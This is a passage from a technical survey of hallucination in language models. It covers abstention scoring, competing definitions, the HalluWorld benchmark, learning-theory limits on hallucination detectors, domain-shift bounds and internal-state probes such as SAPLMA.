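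It is unclear why the rates differ, because the developers do not disclose enough about their training methods. Google may have rewarded abstention directly, chosen different fine-tuning examples or done something else. A lower rate also does not necessarily mean that a model is better at judging what it knows. The model in the 100-question example would have a hallucination rate of 35% with a target of 0.5 and 6% with a target of 0.75, although its knowledge and its judgement of its chances of being right are the same in both cases.

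Hallucination rates depend on settings as well as training. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the launch, lists the increase from Argon's 4% to 11% among Carbon's drawbacks, but Carbon's rate at medium effort is the same as Argon's.

A model could also have learned to abstain on questions that resemble this benchmark's and still guess elsewhere. Artificial Analysis has checked for a simpler problem, whether models have seen the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. But the private questions have the same style as the public ones, so the check cannot rule out that models have learned to abstain only on questions in that style. Developers' own reports do not always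 provide the missing evidence. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

### Scoreboards since 2025

Some scoreboards now reward abstention. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, it gave AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-correct replies that are not hallucinations a weight of 5%. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 4 wrong, and abstains on the other 36, earns 6 points for accuracy and 4.5 for avoiding hallucination. If it guessed on the 36 and got 30% of them right, its accuracy would rise to about 71%, but all its non-correct replies would be hallucinations, and its total would fall from 10.5 points to 7.1.

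The same Index gives a 10% weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions. A model that guessed only on this test would gain. Kalai and colleagues warned about this mixture of incentives, although a model that could tell which scoring applied would face no conflict between them.

Model rankings already depend on the measure used. On an older leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but ranked third by net score because about 37% of its replies were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first by net score with fewer right answers. When Google released Argon, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on the Index partly to fewer hallucinations, so caution can now improve a model's headline score.

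It is still uncertain whether such rewards cause developers to build more cautious models. OpenAI researchers proposed confidence targets in 2025, but more than a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on most of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A direct test would be to post-train two copies of one base model, one with right-or-wrong rewards and the other with penalties for errors. Requiring both to answer every question afterwards would show how many questions the cautious copy could have answered correctly but declined.

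## Competing definitions of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* opens with an example chosen because researchers would label it differently. A prompt contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London, then asks where Holmes lives. The language model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering, where a model works without a supplied text, might disagree because the reply is true.

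Two researchers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a reply is a hallucination, because one checks it against the source passage and the other against facts about the world. The usual standard for checking replies has changed several times as language models have taken on new tasks.

### From translation to agents

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* traces the term to 2019 work on machine translation by Lee and colleagues. They studied small changes to an input sentence that caused a system to produce an unrelated translation. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes such output as fluent in the target language but detached from the source. Researchers could identify a hallucination by comparing the translation with the input sentence, without checking whether it was true.

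Researchers on summarisation also judged output against a source text. In 2020, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues wrote that a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the source document, even if that part is true. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues helped to establish the standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from it. According to the source in Brunello's example, apples can be green, yellow or red. The reply that apples can only be blue is an intrinsic hallucination, and the reply that all apples are delicious is an extrinsic one.

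Chatbots often answer without any source document, so researchers began to check answers against facts about the world. A widely cited survey by Huang and colleagues sorts hallucinations by factuality (agreement with real-world facts) and faithfulness (agreement with the user's instructions, the supplied text and the model's own reasoning). Naming Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon is a factuality error. If a supplied text gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and the model answers 1,083 metres, the answer is unfaithful to the text. A true reply can also be unfaithful, as in Brunello's example of a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish that replies, in English, that the capital is Paris.

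For agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, the reference can be the state of a computer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* gives the example of an agent that has to press "Submit" on a payment form. The form has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent hallucinates a "Submit" button, tries to click it, and writes that it is doing so.

### Separating hallucination from factual error

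Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argue against using the world as the reference. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treat factual error as a separate problem. Questions about the Olympics show the difference:

- A model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the 2024 Games in Paris this is false, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination.
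- A supplied document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. This is true of the world, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

One reason to separate the two problems is that they need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which requires no new knowledge, whereas looking up current documents would correct the answer about Tokyo. Bang and colleagues also argue that the truth can be controversial and hard to establish, while the training data and the input are a reference internal to the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation and credits it to Augenstein and colleagues.

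The internal reference is hard to use because most developers do not publish their training data. Bang and colleagues therefore rely on stand-ins. They ask questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. These tests cover the two extremes well, but they cannot show whether a model's claim about an obscure person has support somewhere in trillions of tokens.

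The proposal also changes the meaning of older terms. Suppose a model summarises an article about the Eiffel Tower's height and adds, correctly, that the tower opened in 1889. Ji and colleagues would call this an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. HalluLens would call it intrinsic, because its intrinsic category includes statements the input does not support, and it defines "extrinsic" in relation to the training data. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict either the training data or external reality.

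### Formal definitions side by side

The proofs about hallucination needed mathematically precise definitions. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another such definition. HalluLens defines hallucination in words, but specifically enough to compare with these.

| Source | An output is a hallucination if | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | It is a factoid outside F, the set of factoids that the source of the documents produces with probability above zero | The distribution of documents |
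| Kalai and colleagues | It belongs to E, the set of errors among plausible texts | Whatever divides valid texts from errors |
| Xu and colleagues | h(s) ≠ f(s), where h(s) is the model's answer to question s and f(s) is the correct one | A computable function with one correct answer per question |
| Li and colleagues | It is outside F(q), the set of acceptable responses to query q | A list of acceptable responses |
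| Bang and colleagues | It is inconsistent with the training data or the input | The training data and the prompt |

Under Xu and colleagues' strict definition, a model hallucinates if it never stops making such errors, however long it trains. The table instead gives their test for a single answer.

Three outputs show how far the definitions differ. In the first, the added fact, a model summarizes an article and includes an opening date, 1889, that is not in the article. In the second, the copied myth, a model given no document repeats a claim from its training data that people use only 10% of their brains. In the third, the lucky guess, a model correctly answers a question about Lena's birthday, which is not in its training data.

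| Definition | Added fact | Copied myth | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | No | No | No |
| Kalai and colleagues, with E as the set of plausible falsehoods | No | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues, with f giving the true answer | Yes, unless it is in the one correct summary | Yes | No |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

HalluLens and the definition of Kalai and colleagues give opposite answers in all three cases.

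Some of these verdicts are side effects of simplifying assumptions. Kalai and Vempala assume that every document is true, so they can define a fact as anything the source might state. On the real web, that definition would count a popular myth as a fact. They point out that they could define facts independently of the documents with some extra notation, and the copied myth would then be a hallucination. The lucky guess passes their test because it is checked against the whole source of documents, including those the model never saw.

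Xu and colleagues allow one correct answer per question, which works for arithmetic but not for summaries, because even a good paraphrase would differ from the designated text. Li and colleagues allow many acceptable responses but compare them by form, so they concede that a response with the right meaning but unlisted wording would still count as a hallucination. They also add a category called procedural hallucination, for responses that are entirely true but have no support in the training data. A correctly guessed birthday belongs to this category, but it should also be on the list of acceptable responses, so their two rules conflict.

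Researchers who use the same kind of reference can also define hallucination differently. HALoGEN, a benchmark by Ravichander et al. (2025), sorts hallucinations by their likely origin in the training data. One type is an error from incorrect knowledge in that data, such as the copied myth. HalluLens, by contrast, excludes any statement that some part of the training data supports.

Reasoning mistakes are another disputed case. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala noted that people often class mistakes on rule-governed facts, such as sums, as reasoning errors instead of hallucinations. But in 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an example of an intrinsic hallucination.

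### The world-model definition

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, proposes a template that is meant to include the earlier definitions as special cases. An evaluator has to specify four things:

- The reference world model, W, fixes what is true for the task. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations can occur. It may be a document, a database or a computer simulation.
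- The view function, V, determines which part of that world the model can see.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function, T, uses W and P to mark each claim as true, false or unknown.

The evaluator then splits the output y into separate claims, C(y). For an input x,

y is a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

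One worked example is a summary of a news article about a company called TechCorp. In the article, quarterly revenue is $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and the chief executive, Jane Smith, blames supply-chain disruption. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but has TechCorp exceeding expectations and Smith praising its strong performance. W is the set of facts in the article, V gives the model the full text, and P ranks the article above any outside knowledge. T marks the revenue claim as true and the other two as false. The summary is a hallucination because at least one of its claims is false.

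The same method explains the disagreement about Sherlock Holmes. The claim that Holmes has no address is false if the passage is the reference and overrides outside knowledge, but true if the real world is the reference. The framework does not specify which reference to use, but it requires an evaluator to state which one applies.

The framework handles the added fact less well. Suppose the summary also said, correctly, that TechCorp has its headquarters in Ohio. The article does not mention the headquarters, so an evaluator would naturally mark the claim "unknown", and the formula would leave it out because it counts only false claims. Maynez and colleagues would call the claim a hallucination. An evaluator can get the same result by treating anything missing from the article as false, but then the older definition comes from the evaluator's rule, not the framework.

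The formula also fits poorly with the explanation around it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* reserves the term for mistaken beliefs about the world. It excludes planning errors, in which an agent has correct beliefs but chooses a bad action, and incentive errors, in which a model may have an internal signal of uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confident answers. The formula, however, depends only on what the model wrote. An invented birthday is a false claim whether the model has stored a wrong date or is guessing despite its uncertainty, so the formula counts both cases as hallucinations. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the model.

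### What the evaluator still has to decide

Splitting an answer into claims can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. Suppose a model always writes biographies with 20 claims, one of them false. Under the formula, each whole biography counts as a hallucination, so the model's rate is 100%. Counted by claim, its rate is 5%. Kalai and colleagues treat an open-ended response with one or more falsehoods as a single error, but acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination.

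A definition of hallucination also needs a rule for hedged statements. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* treats "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and would evaluate the hedged one only if it included a checkable detail, such as a 70% probability. Under this rule, a model could lower its measured hallucination rate by adding "probably" to every claim.

Open-domain questions have no complete reference world. The paper recommends a limited, dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. It acknowledges that an evaluation then measures consistency with that source, not absolute truth, and that conflict policies can be subjective. The evaluator may also lack some of the context. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones, and the mistake can't be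 seen in either the prompt or the reply.

These objections limit what the framework can do, but they apply to every other definition too. In practice, the framework lets two teams that report different hallucination rates find out whether they used different references, conflict rules or ways of counting. If a developer reports that a method reduces hallucinations by 40%, a reader needs this information to know what was reduced.

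### HalluWorld

The framework is easiest to apply in an artificial world, where a computer can work out what is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built a benchmark on this principle, with three settings:

- Gridworlds are small maps of square cells containing objects, doors and hazards such as fire and floods. There are 839 questions about them.
- Chess positions come from real puzzles, which the program alters by playing further random legal moves. There are 350 questions.
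- Terminal tasks use records of an AI agent doing software work on a Linux computer. There are 529 questions, each with up to 60,000 characters of text from the session.

Perceptual questions ask about something directly visible. Memory questions require the model to track changes, and causal questions usually ask what will happen next. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that the evidence is insufficient, and compound questions combine several pieces of information. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the board always shows the full position.

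GPT-5.5, with extended thinking, had the lowest overall rate in every setting. Its percentages of hallucinated answers were:

| Question type | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Causal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | – | 23.1% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

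The model almost always recognised when evidence was missing in a simple gridworld, but failed to in nearly a quarter of such questions in the terminal. The pattern was reversed for causal questions. The definition was the same throughout, so differences in definition cannot explain these gaps. A shared definition would make hallucination rates easier to interpret, but the rate on one task would still be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

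Extended thinking had mixed effects. In gridworlds, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causal errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. In chess, GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it. Token limits may explain part of these differences, because Liu and colleagues generally gave models 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for thinking.

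Some tests varied what the conflict policy applied to by adding written information to what the model could observe. On one gridworld level, Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% with one, even though the notice was accurate. In chess, a misleading text code for the position raised GPT-5.5's rate of wrong answers from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the prompt also included the correct board.

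The benchmark asks for short answers in a fixed format, which avoids the problem of splitting text into claims and makes scoring reliable. But the format also means that every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, including those that many people would call reasoning errors, such as wrongly predicting which cells a flood will reach. The terminal labels are less independent than the chess labels because a chess engine computes the chess answers, whereas GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions from records of the computer's files and judged which were answerable. The models in the study are no longer the newest, so its error rates are a better guide to how tasks differ than to what current models can do.

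### Objections to the word

"Hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind. According to Li and colleagues, psychiatrists such as Jean-Étienne Dominique Esquirol later narrowed its meaning to false perceptions without an external stimulus. This medical meaning fits language models badly, because a model that makes up someone's birthday is not perceiving anything.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for the truth. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) report in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that Hicks and colleagues object to "hallucination" because a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive it. This fits the account of pretraining as matching a corpus. But if indifference is the fault, correct answers share it, because the same process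 produces them. "Bullshit" may describe how a model works well, but it cannot separate the answers that a detector should flag from those it should pass.

Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for unintentionally filling gaps in memory with invented details. The term fits an invented birthday better than a summary that contradicts the article the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* argues that replacing such a common word is unrealistic. Researchers who adopted the new term would still have to decide whether to label the added fact about 1889 a confabulation.

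Users may have something broader in mind than any of these definitions. Müller and colleagues asked 193 people to write prompts in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations, then rate the replies on ten five-point items. The researchers converted the ratings into scores from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning that people found the replies more reliable. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether sources could be verified, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Nobody checked whether the replies were true, so the scores record only impressions. They suggest that people object to confident presentation and untraceable sources as well as to false content.

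### Formal definitions without agreement

Surveys of the literature have found that definitions of hallucination vary. According to Müller and colleagues, Maleki and colleagues searched 14 bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage, and Venkit and colleagues reviewed 103 publications and found that the definition drifted. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examined papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined hallucination as confident incorrectness. Kalai and Vempala wrote that there was no clear agreement on what counts as a hallucination, so they chose a setting with clear-cut facts.

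The proofs depend on formal definitions of hallucination, but Brunello complains that the field lacks an objective, measurable quantity that identifies hallucinations beyond dispute. Both can be true, because most of these definitions refer to something that nobody can inspect in practice, such as the full distribution of documents or a function that gives the correct answer to every question. HalluWorld's labels are measurable, but only inside worlds that its designers built.

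Formal definitions therefore exist, but researchers have not agreed on one. An invented birthday that is wrong and appears nowhere in the training data is a hallucination under every definition in the tables. But the definitions conflict over added facts, copied myths, lucky guesses and reasoning errors, so the choice of definition matters most for datasets that contain many of these.

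## What learning theory says about training a detector

A detector learns what counts as a hallucination from its training examples, so conflicting definitions can affect it only through the labels on those examples. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data, addresses which kinds of examples a detector needs and how well a detector trained on one dataset can do on another with different texts or labels.

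### The detection game

Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas (2025) study the need for examples using a game modelled on generation in the limit, a problem in which a learner sees valid strings and has to produce new ones. An adversary picks a set of true statements, K, from a numbered list of candidate sets that may be infinite. The detector knows the list but not which set the adversary picked. The game represents the language model as G, the set of everything it can output, and the model counts as hallucinating if G contains any statement outside K.

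At each step, the adversary reveals a statement from K, and every statement in K must eventually appear. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to a given candidate set and whether the model can output it. It then classifies the model as hallucinating or not. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its classifications are correct. It must do this for every choice of K, model and order of the statements.

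### Detection from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could identify K in the limit from the same statements. This means that the learner names the right candidate after a finite number of steps and never changes its answer. Mark Gold introduced this problem in 1967.

In their example, the statements are whole numbers, and candidate i is the set of multiples of i. Suppose K is the multiples of 6. Once the adversary shows 6, the learner can rule out the multiples of 4, which do not include it. But no example can rule out the multiples of 1, 2 or 3, because these sets contain every multiple of 6. True statements therefore let the learner rule out a candidate that is missing part of K, but not one that contains all of K and other numbers too.

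*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) shows that a learner can still identify K in this case, using only the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. After seeing 24 it guesses the multiples of 24, after 36 the multiples of 12, and after 30 the multiples of 6. No later number will change that last guess. A detector that has reached it can identify an output of 9 as a hallucination, because 9 is not a multiple of 6.

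In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition that makes identification possible. Every candidate must have a finite "tell-tale" set of members, and no other candidate strictly inside it may contain that whole set. A learner that has seen the tell-tale set can then guess that candidate without the risk that the true one lies strictly inside it. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough, since any candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out that the existence of tell-tale sets is not sufficient, because the learner also needs a way to find them.

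Many simple lists fail the condition. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) discusses a list containing the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers except that one. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of integers also fits a candidate that omits an integer outside that collection.

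Their argument about identification also applies to detection. Suppose the model can output every integer, so that it hallucinates only if K omits one. The adversary lists the integers in a fixed order but withholds 100. The detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates, because K may omit 100. The adversary then reveals 100, withholds a later integer, and waits for the detector to report hallucination again. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector has reported that it does infinitely many times.

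According to Charikar and colleagues, the same lists are identifiable when the examples are drawn at random instead of presented in a malicious order. For those lists, the learner's chance of a wrong guess can fall exponentially as it sees more examples. No learner can bring that chance down to zero for the other lists.

They also show that the integer list becomes learnable if the learner may make two guesses and needs only one to be right. It always guesses "all integers", and its other guess omits the first integer it has not yet seen. This would not help a detector, though, because a model that outputs every integer is hallucinating under the second guess but not under the first.

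### Why detection is as hard as identification

An identifier can easily be turned into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements on a list of all possible statements against the identifier's current guess at the set of true ones. It reports a hallucination if the model can output any statement it has checked that is outside the guessed set. The verdict stays correct once the guess is right and the detector has checked far enough to reach the first false statement on the list that the model can output, if there is one.

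Turning a detector into an identifier takes more work. The identifier discards every candidate that lacks a statement the adversary has shown. Candidates that are too large can pass this test, so the identifier treats each remaining candidate as an imaginary language model that outputs exactly that set, and runs a copy of the detector on it. If K is the multiples of 6, an imaginary model that outputs the multiples of 3 can output 9, which is not in K, so the detector eventually flags it. The identifier names the first candidate on the list that passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so it eventually settles on K.

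### Adding labelled errors

Detection becomes possible for every numbered list if the adversary has to show all statements, true and false, with correct labels. Karbasi and colleagues prove this with a detector that reports a hallucination if the model can output any statement labelled false so far. Any false statement that the model can output will eventually appear with its label, so the detector will eventually catch it. In the integer example, seeing 100 labelled false would settle whether the model hallucinates.

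Gold had already proved a similar result for identification. A learner given labelled examples can identify the target on any numbered list, as *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

Karbasi and colleagues see their theorem as support for training with human feedback. The theorem does show that labelled errors can provide information that no number of true statements contains. But the detector in the proof is a lookup table, which only has to classify false statements that someone has already labelled. To be useful, a probe must also classify false statements that no one has labelled.

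The impossibility result also has little bearing on most probes, because researchers train them on both hallucinated and sound answers. It matters more for a detector trained only on a trusted source, such as an encyclopedia.

### What the game leaves out

A learner that succeeds in the limit is eventually right, but no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until it sees a string of odd length and then switch, so it is eventually right in either case. But even after a million strings of even length, the next may be odd, so no number of them confirms the guess. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector would need.

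The detector in this game also gives one verdict on the whole model, whereas users want to know about a particular answer. Judging single statements in the limit is trivial, even without labelled errors. A detector can mark each statement false until that statement appears among the true examples. It will eventually be right about every statement, but until then it rejects every truth it has not been shown. A verdict on the whole model is not very informative either, since standard language models give some probability to almost any text and would nearly always count as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could determine when the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

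The game has no prompts, although whether an answer such as "Canberra" is right depends on the question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their generation game to include prompts. For detection, one could combine each question and answer into a single statement, but for a summary that statement would have to include the whole source article.

Finally, the game assumes a single fixed set of truths and no labelling mistakes. Even one mistake can matter when a detector is trained only on statements labelled true. Li, Jiang and colleagues consider sets that each omit exactly one integer. A learner can identify the right set from true examples by guessing that the first integer it has not seen is the missing one. If one example may be false, the adversary can show every integer, including the missing one, and the learner cannot tell which one that was.

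### Moving a detector to a second dataset

Conflicting definitions change labels systematically, so a different kind of theory is needed to study their effect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed how a classifier trained on one dataset, the source, performs on another, the target. Their work is not about hallucination. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to a new user. But the result applies to any classifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, including a probe with a cut-off. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

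target error ≤ source error + distance + λ

The distance measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that detectors of the chosen type can register. Suppose two linear probes disagree on 5% of the source answers and 30% of the target answers, a gap of 25 percentage points. The distance is the largest such gap across all pairs of probes. It does not depend on the labels, so researchers can study it before anyone annotates the target dataset.

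The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two datasets that any single detector of that type can reach. With a source error of 5%, a distance of 10% and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a particular detector may still work well when the bound is large. If λ is large, however, no detector of that type can work well on both datasets.

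Ben-David and colleagues tested the role of distance by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Classifiers trained on reviews of other product types made more errors on clothing reviews when the two sets of reviews were further apart. The researchers treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. They expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. Their spam example assumes that users mostly agree on what spam is, but researchers who label hallucinations cannot safely assume such agreement.

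### Opposite labels on the same outputs

Suppose two datasets contain the same model outputs but give opposite labels to 20% of them. Dataset A might label a true statement as a hallucination if the source article doesn't contain it, while dataset B labels only false statements as hallucinations. The distance between the two sets of inputs is zero because the inputs are identical.

A detector that uses only the output gives each output the same verdict in both datasets. For each disputed output, that verdict is wrong in exactly one dataset. The detector's two error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them must be 10% or higher.

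| Detector | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A's rule perfectly | 0% | 20% |
| Follows B's rule perfectly | 20% | 0% |
| Follows each rule on half of the disputed outputs | 10% | 10% |

Any mistake on an undisputed output adds to both error rates, so the smallest possible λ is 20%. For a detector that follows A's rule perfectly, the bound of 0 + 0 + 20% is exact.

More data from A cannot lower this limit, because even a million extra examples would only teach the detector A's rule more precisely. In their work on combining datasets, Ben-David and colleagues similarly point out that source data different from the target cannot reduce the error below some positive constant. In one of their illustrations, a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples should ignore the source data, even if the supply is infinite.

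Specifying in the detector's input which reference applies removes the conflict. "This summary, judged against the article" and "this summary, judged against the world" are different inputs, so they can have different correct verdicts. The detector still needs access to the article and the relevant facts, as well as training examples for both kinds of judgement. Adding a third dataset labelled by another rule would create the conflict again.

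The size of the conflict in labels limits how much of a detector's drop in performance it can explain. Suppose A labels 50 of 100 outputs as hallucinated, and B labels 20 of those 50 as sound. A detector that scores A's hallucinations 1 and everything else 0 has an AUROC of 1 on A and 0.86 on B, counting ties as half. One that matches B perfectly has an AUROC of 0.80 on A. With finer scores, the worst possible ranking of the disputed outputs would lower these figures to 0.71 and 0.60. So if a detector that is perfect on one of these datasets falls to an AUROC of 0.5 on another, a 20% conflict in labels cannot be the whole reason.

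### How often real labels conflict

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found a much smaller conflict between human labels and those of GPT-5 mini, used as an automatic judge, for 1,853 answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The two sets of labels agreed on 95.3% of the answers, so any detector's error rates against them must add up to at least 4.7%. The judge marked as incorrect 8.5% of the answers that humans considered correct, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The true conflict may be larger, because the researchers had discarded answers that the judge first called hallucinated but called factual on a second check.

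That comparison involved two attempts to judge factual correctness. Conflicts can be larger when the labelling rules differ. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) labelled a wrong answer as an error, not a hallucination, if it came with hesitation or an admission of insufficient knowledge, whereas HalluWorld counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. The Halluscoring annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.94 for each of 17 models. High agreement within a dataset therefore does not show that its labels will match another's.

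Labels can also conflict within a dataset. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) examines image descriptions in which three annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of the characters marked as hallucinated, 80–86% were marked by only one annotator. Some of the marked passages were true, such as a correctly inferred location that was not explicit in the picture.

### Telling changed inputs from changed labels

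A detector can also fail on new data even when the definition stays the same. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two detection scores usually separated correct from incorrect answers well within a single subject, but their AUROCs were only 0.57 and 0.60 when the researchers pooled the subjects. Detection improved when they adjusted each score by comparing the answer with slightly altered versions of it.

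For example, suppose sound arithmetic answers score 1 and hallucinated ones 2, while sound geography answers score 3 and hallucinated ones 4. The AUROC is 1 within each subject, but it drops to 0.75 when equal numbers of all four kinds of answer are pooled, because every hallucinated arithmetic answer scores below every sound geography answer.

λ is also large in this case. The best single cut-off misclassifies half of the answers in one subject and none in the other, so the combined error is 50%, even though the definition is the same for both subjects. A detector that also took the subject as an input would make no errors. A high λ can therefore result from using too simple a type of detector, so it does not prove that the labels conflict.

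Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of the bound that separates these causes. It replaces λ with the average difference between the labels that the source and target rules would give the same inputs. Researchers could estimate this difference for two hallucination datasets by having annotators label the same sample of outputs under both sets of rules. If only 3% of the outputs received different labels but a detector's error rate rose by 30 percentage points on the second dataset, most of the increase would have to come from the change in inputs.

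## How detectors read internal states, and what inflates their scores

Knowing what a detector picks up from a model's internal states helps us find out whether changed inputs or labels make real detectors fail. Researchers have read those states in several ways since 2023. Later tests showed that some of the best scores came from dataset features that have little to do with hallucination.

### SAPLMA, an early probe

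Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal signal of truth to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to call this a misconception from the past. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to other planets. They built a probe called SAPLMA to look for this signal, in four steps:

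1. They collected 6,084 true and false statements. For cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, they turned rows of reference tables into sentences, and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the facts and their opposites.
2. They labelled the statements. The tables supplied most of the labels, and two people checked the scientific facts and discarded 48 doubtful ones.
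3. They fed each statement to a language model with 32 layers and recorded the 4,096 activations at one layer for the final word.
4. They trained a small neural network to turn those activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The network has about 1.1 million weights, enough to memorise a good deal about a few thousand sentences. To check whether it was memorising, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random and retrained it. It fitted only 62.5% of its training data with the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% with the real ones, so it was mostly learning a pattern rather than memorising individual sentences.

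Each test used a topic missing from the probe's training data. At the best layer, the probe's average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. The same network scored only 54% when it read vectors from BERT, an older language model, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal which statements were true.

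Results were weaker on text that a model had written itself. OPT-6.7b generated 245 statements, which three people labelled by searching the web. The probe's best accuracy on them was 64%, although its AUROC at the same layer was 0.76. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it classified too many statements as true. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88, a value chosen using 30% of the statements, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4 judged 84% of the statements correctly when Azaria and Mitchell asked it directly.

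### Negated sentences

The change of topic was a fairly easy test because most of the sentences followed a few templates. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true.

| Layer read by the probe | Scientific facts | Negated facts, with no negations in training | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
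|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

On negated sentences, the first set of probes did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have misjudged the negated version of every sentence it had judged correctly. A probe that called every negated sentence false would have scored about 50%. The probes scored between these two figures, so neither shortcut fully explains their results.

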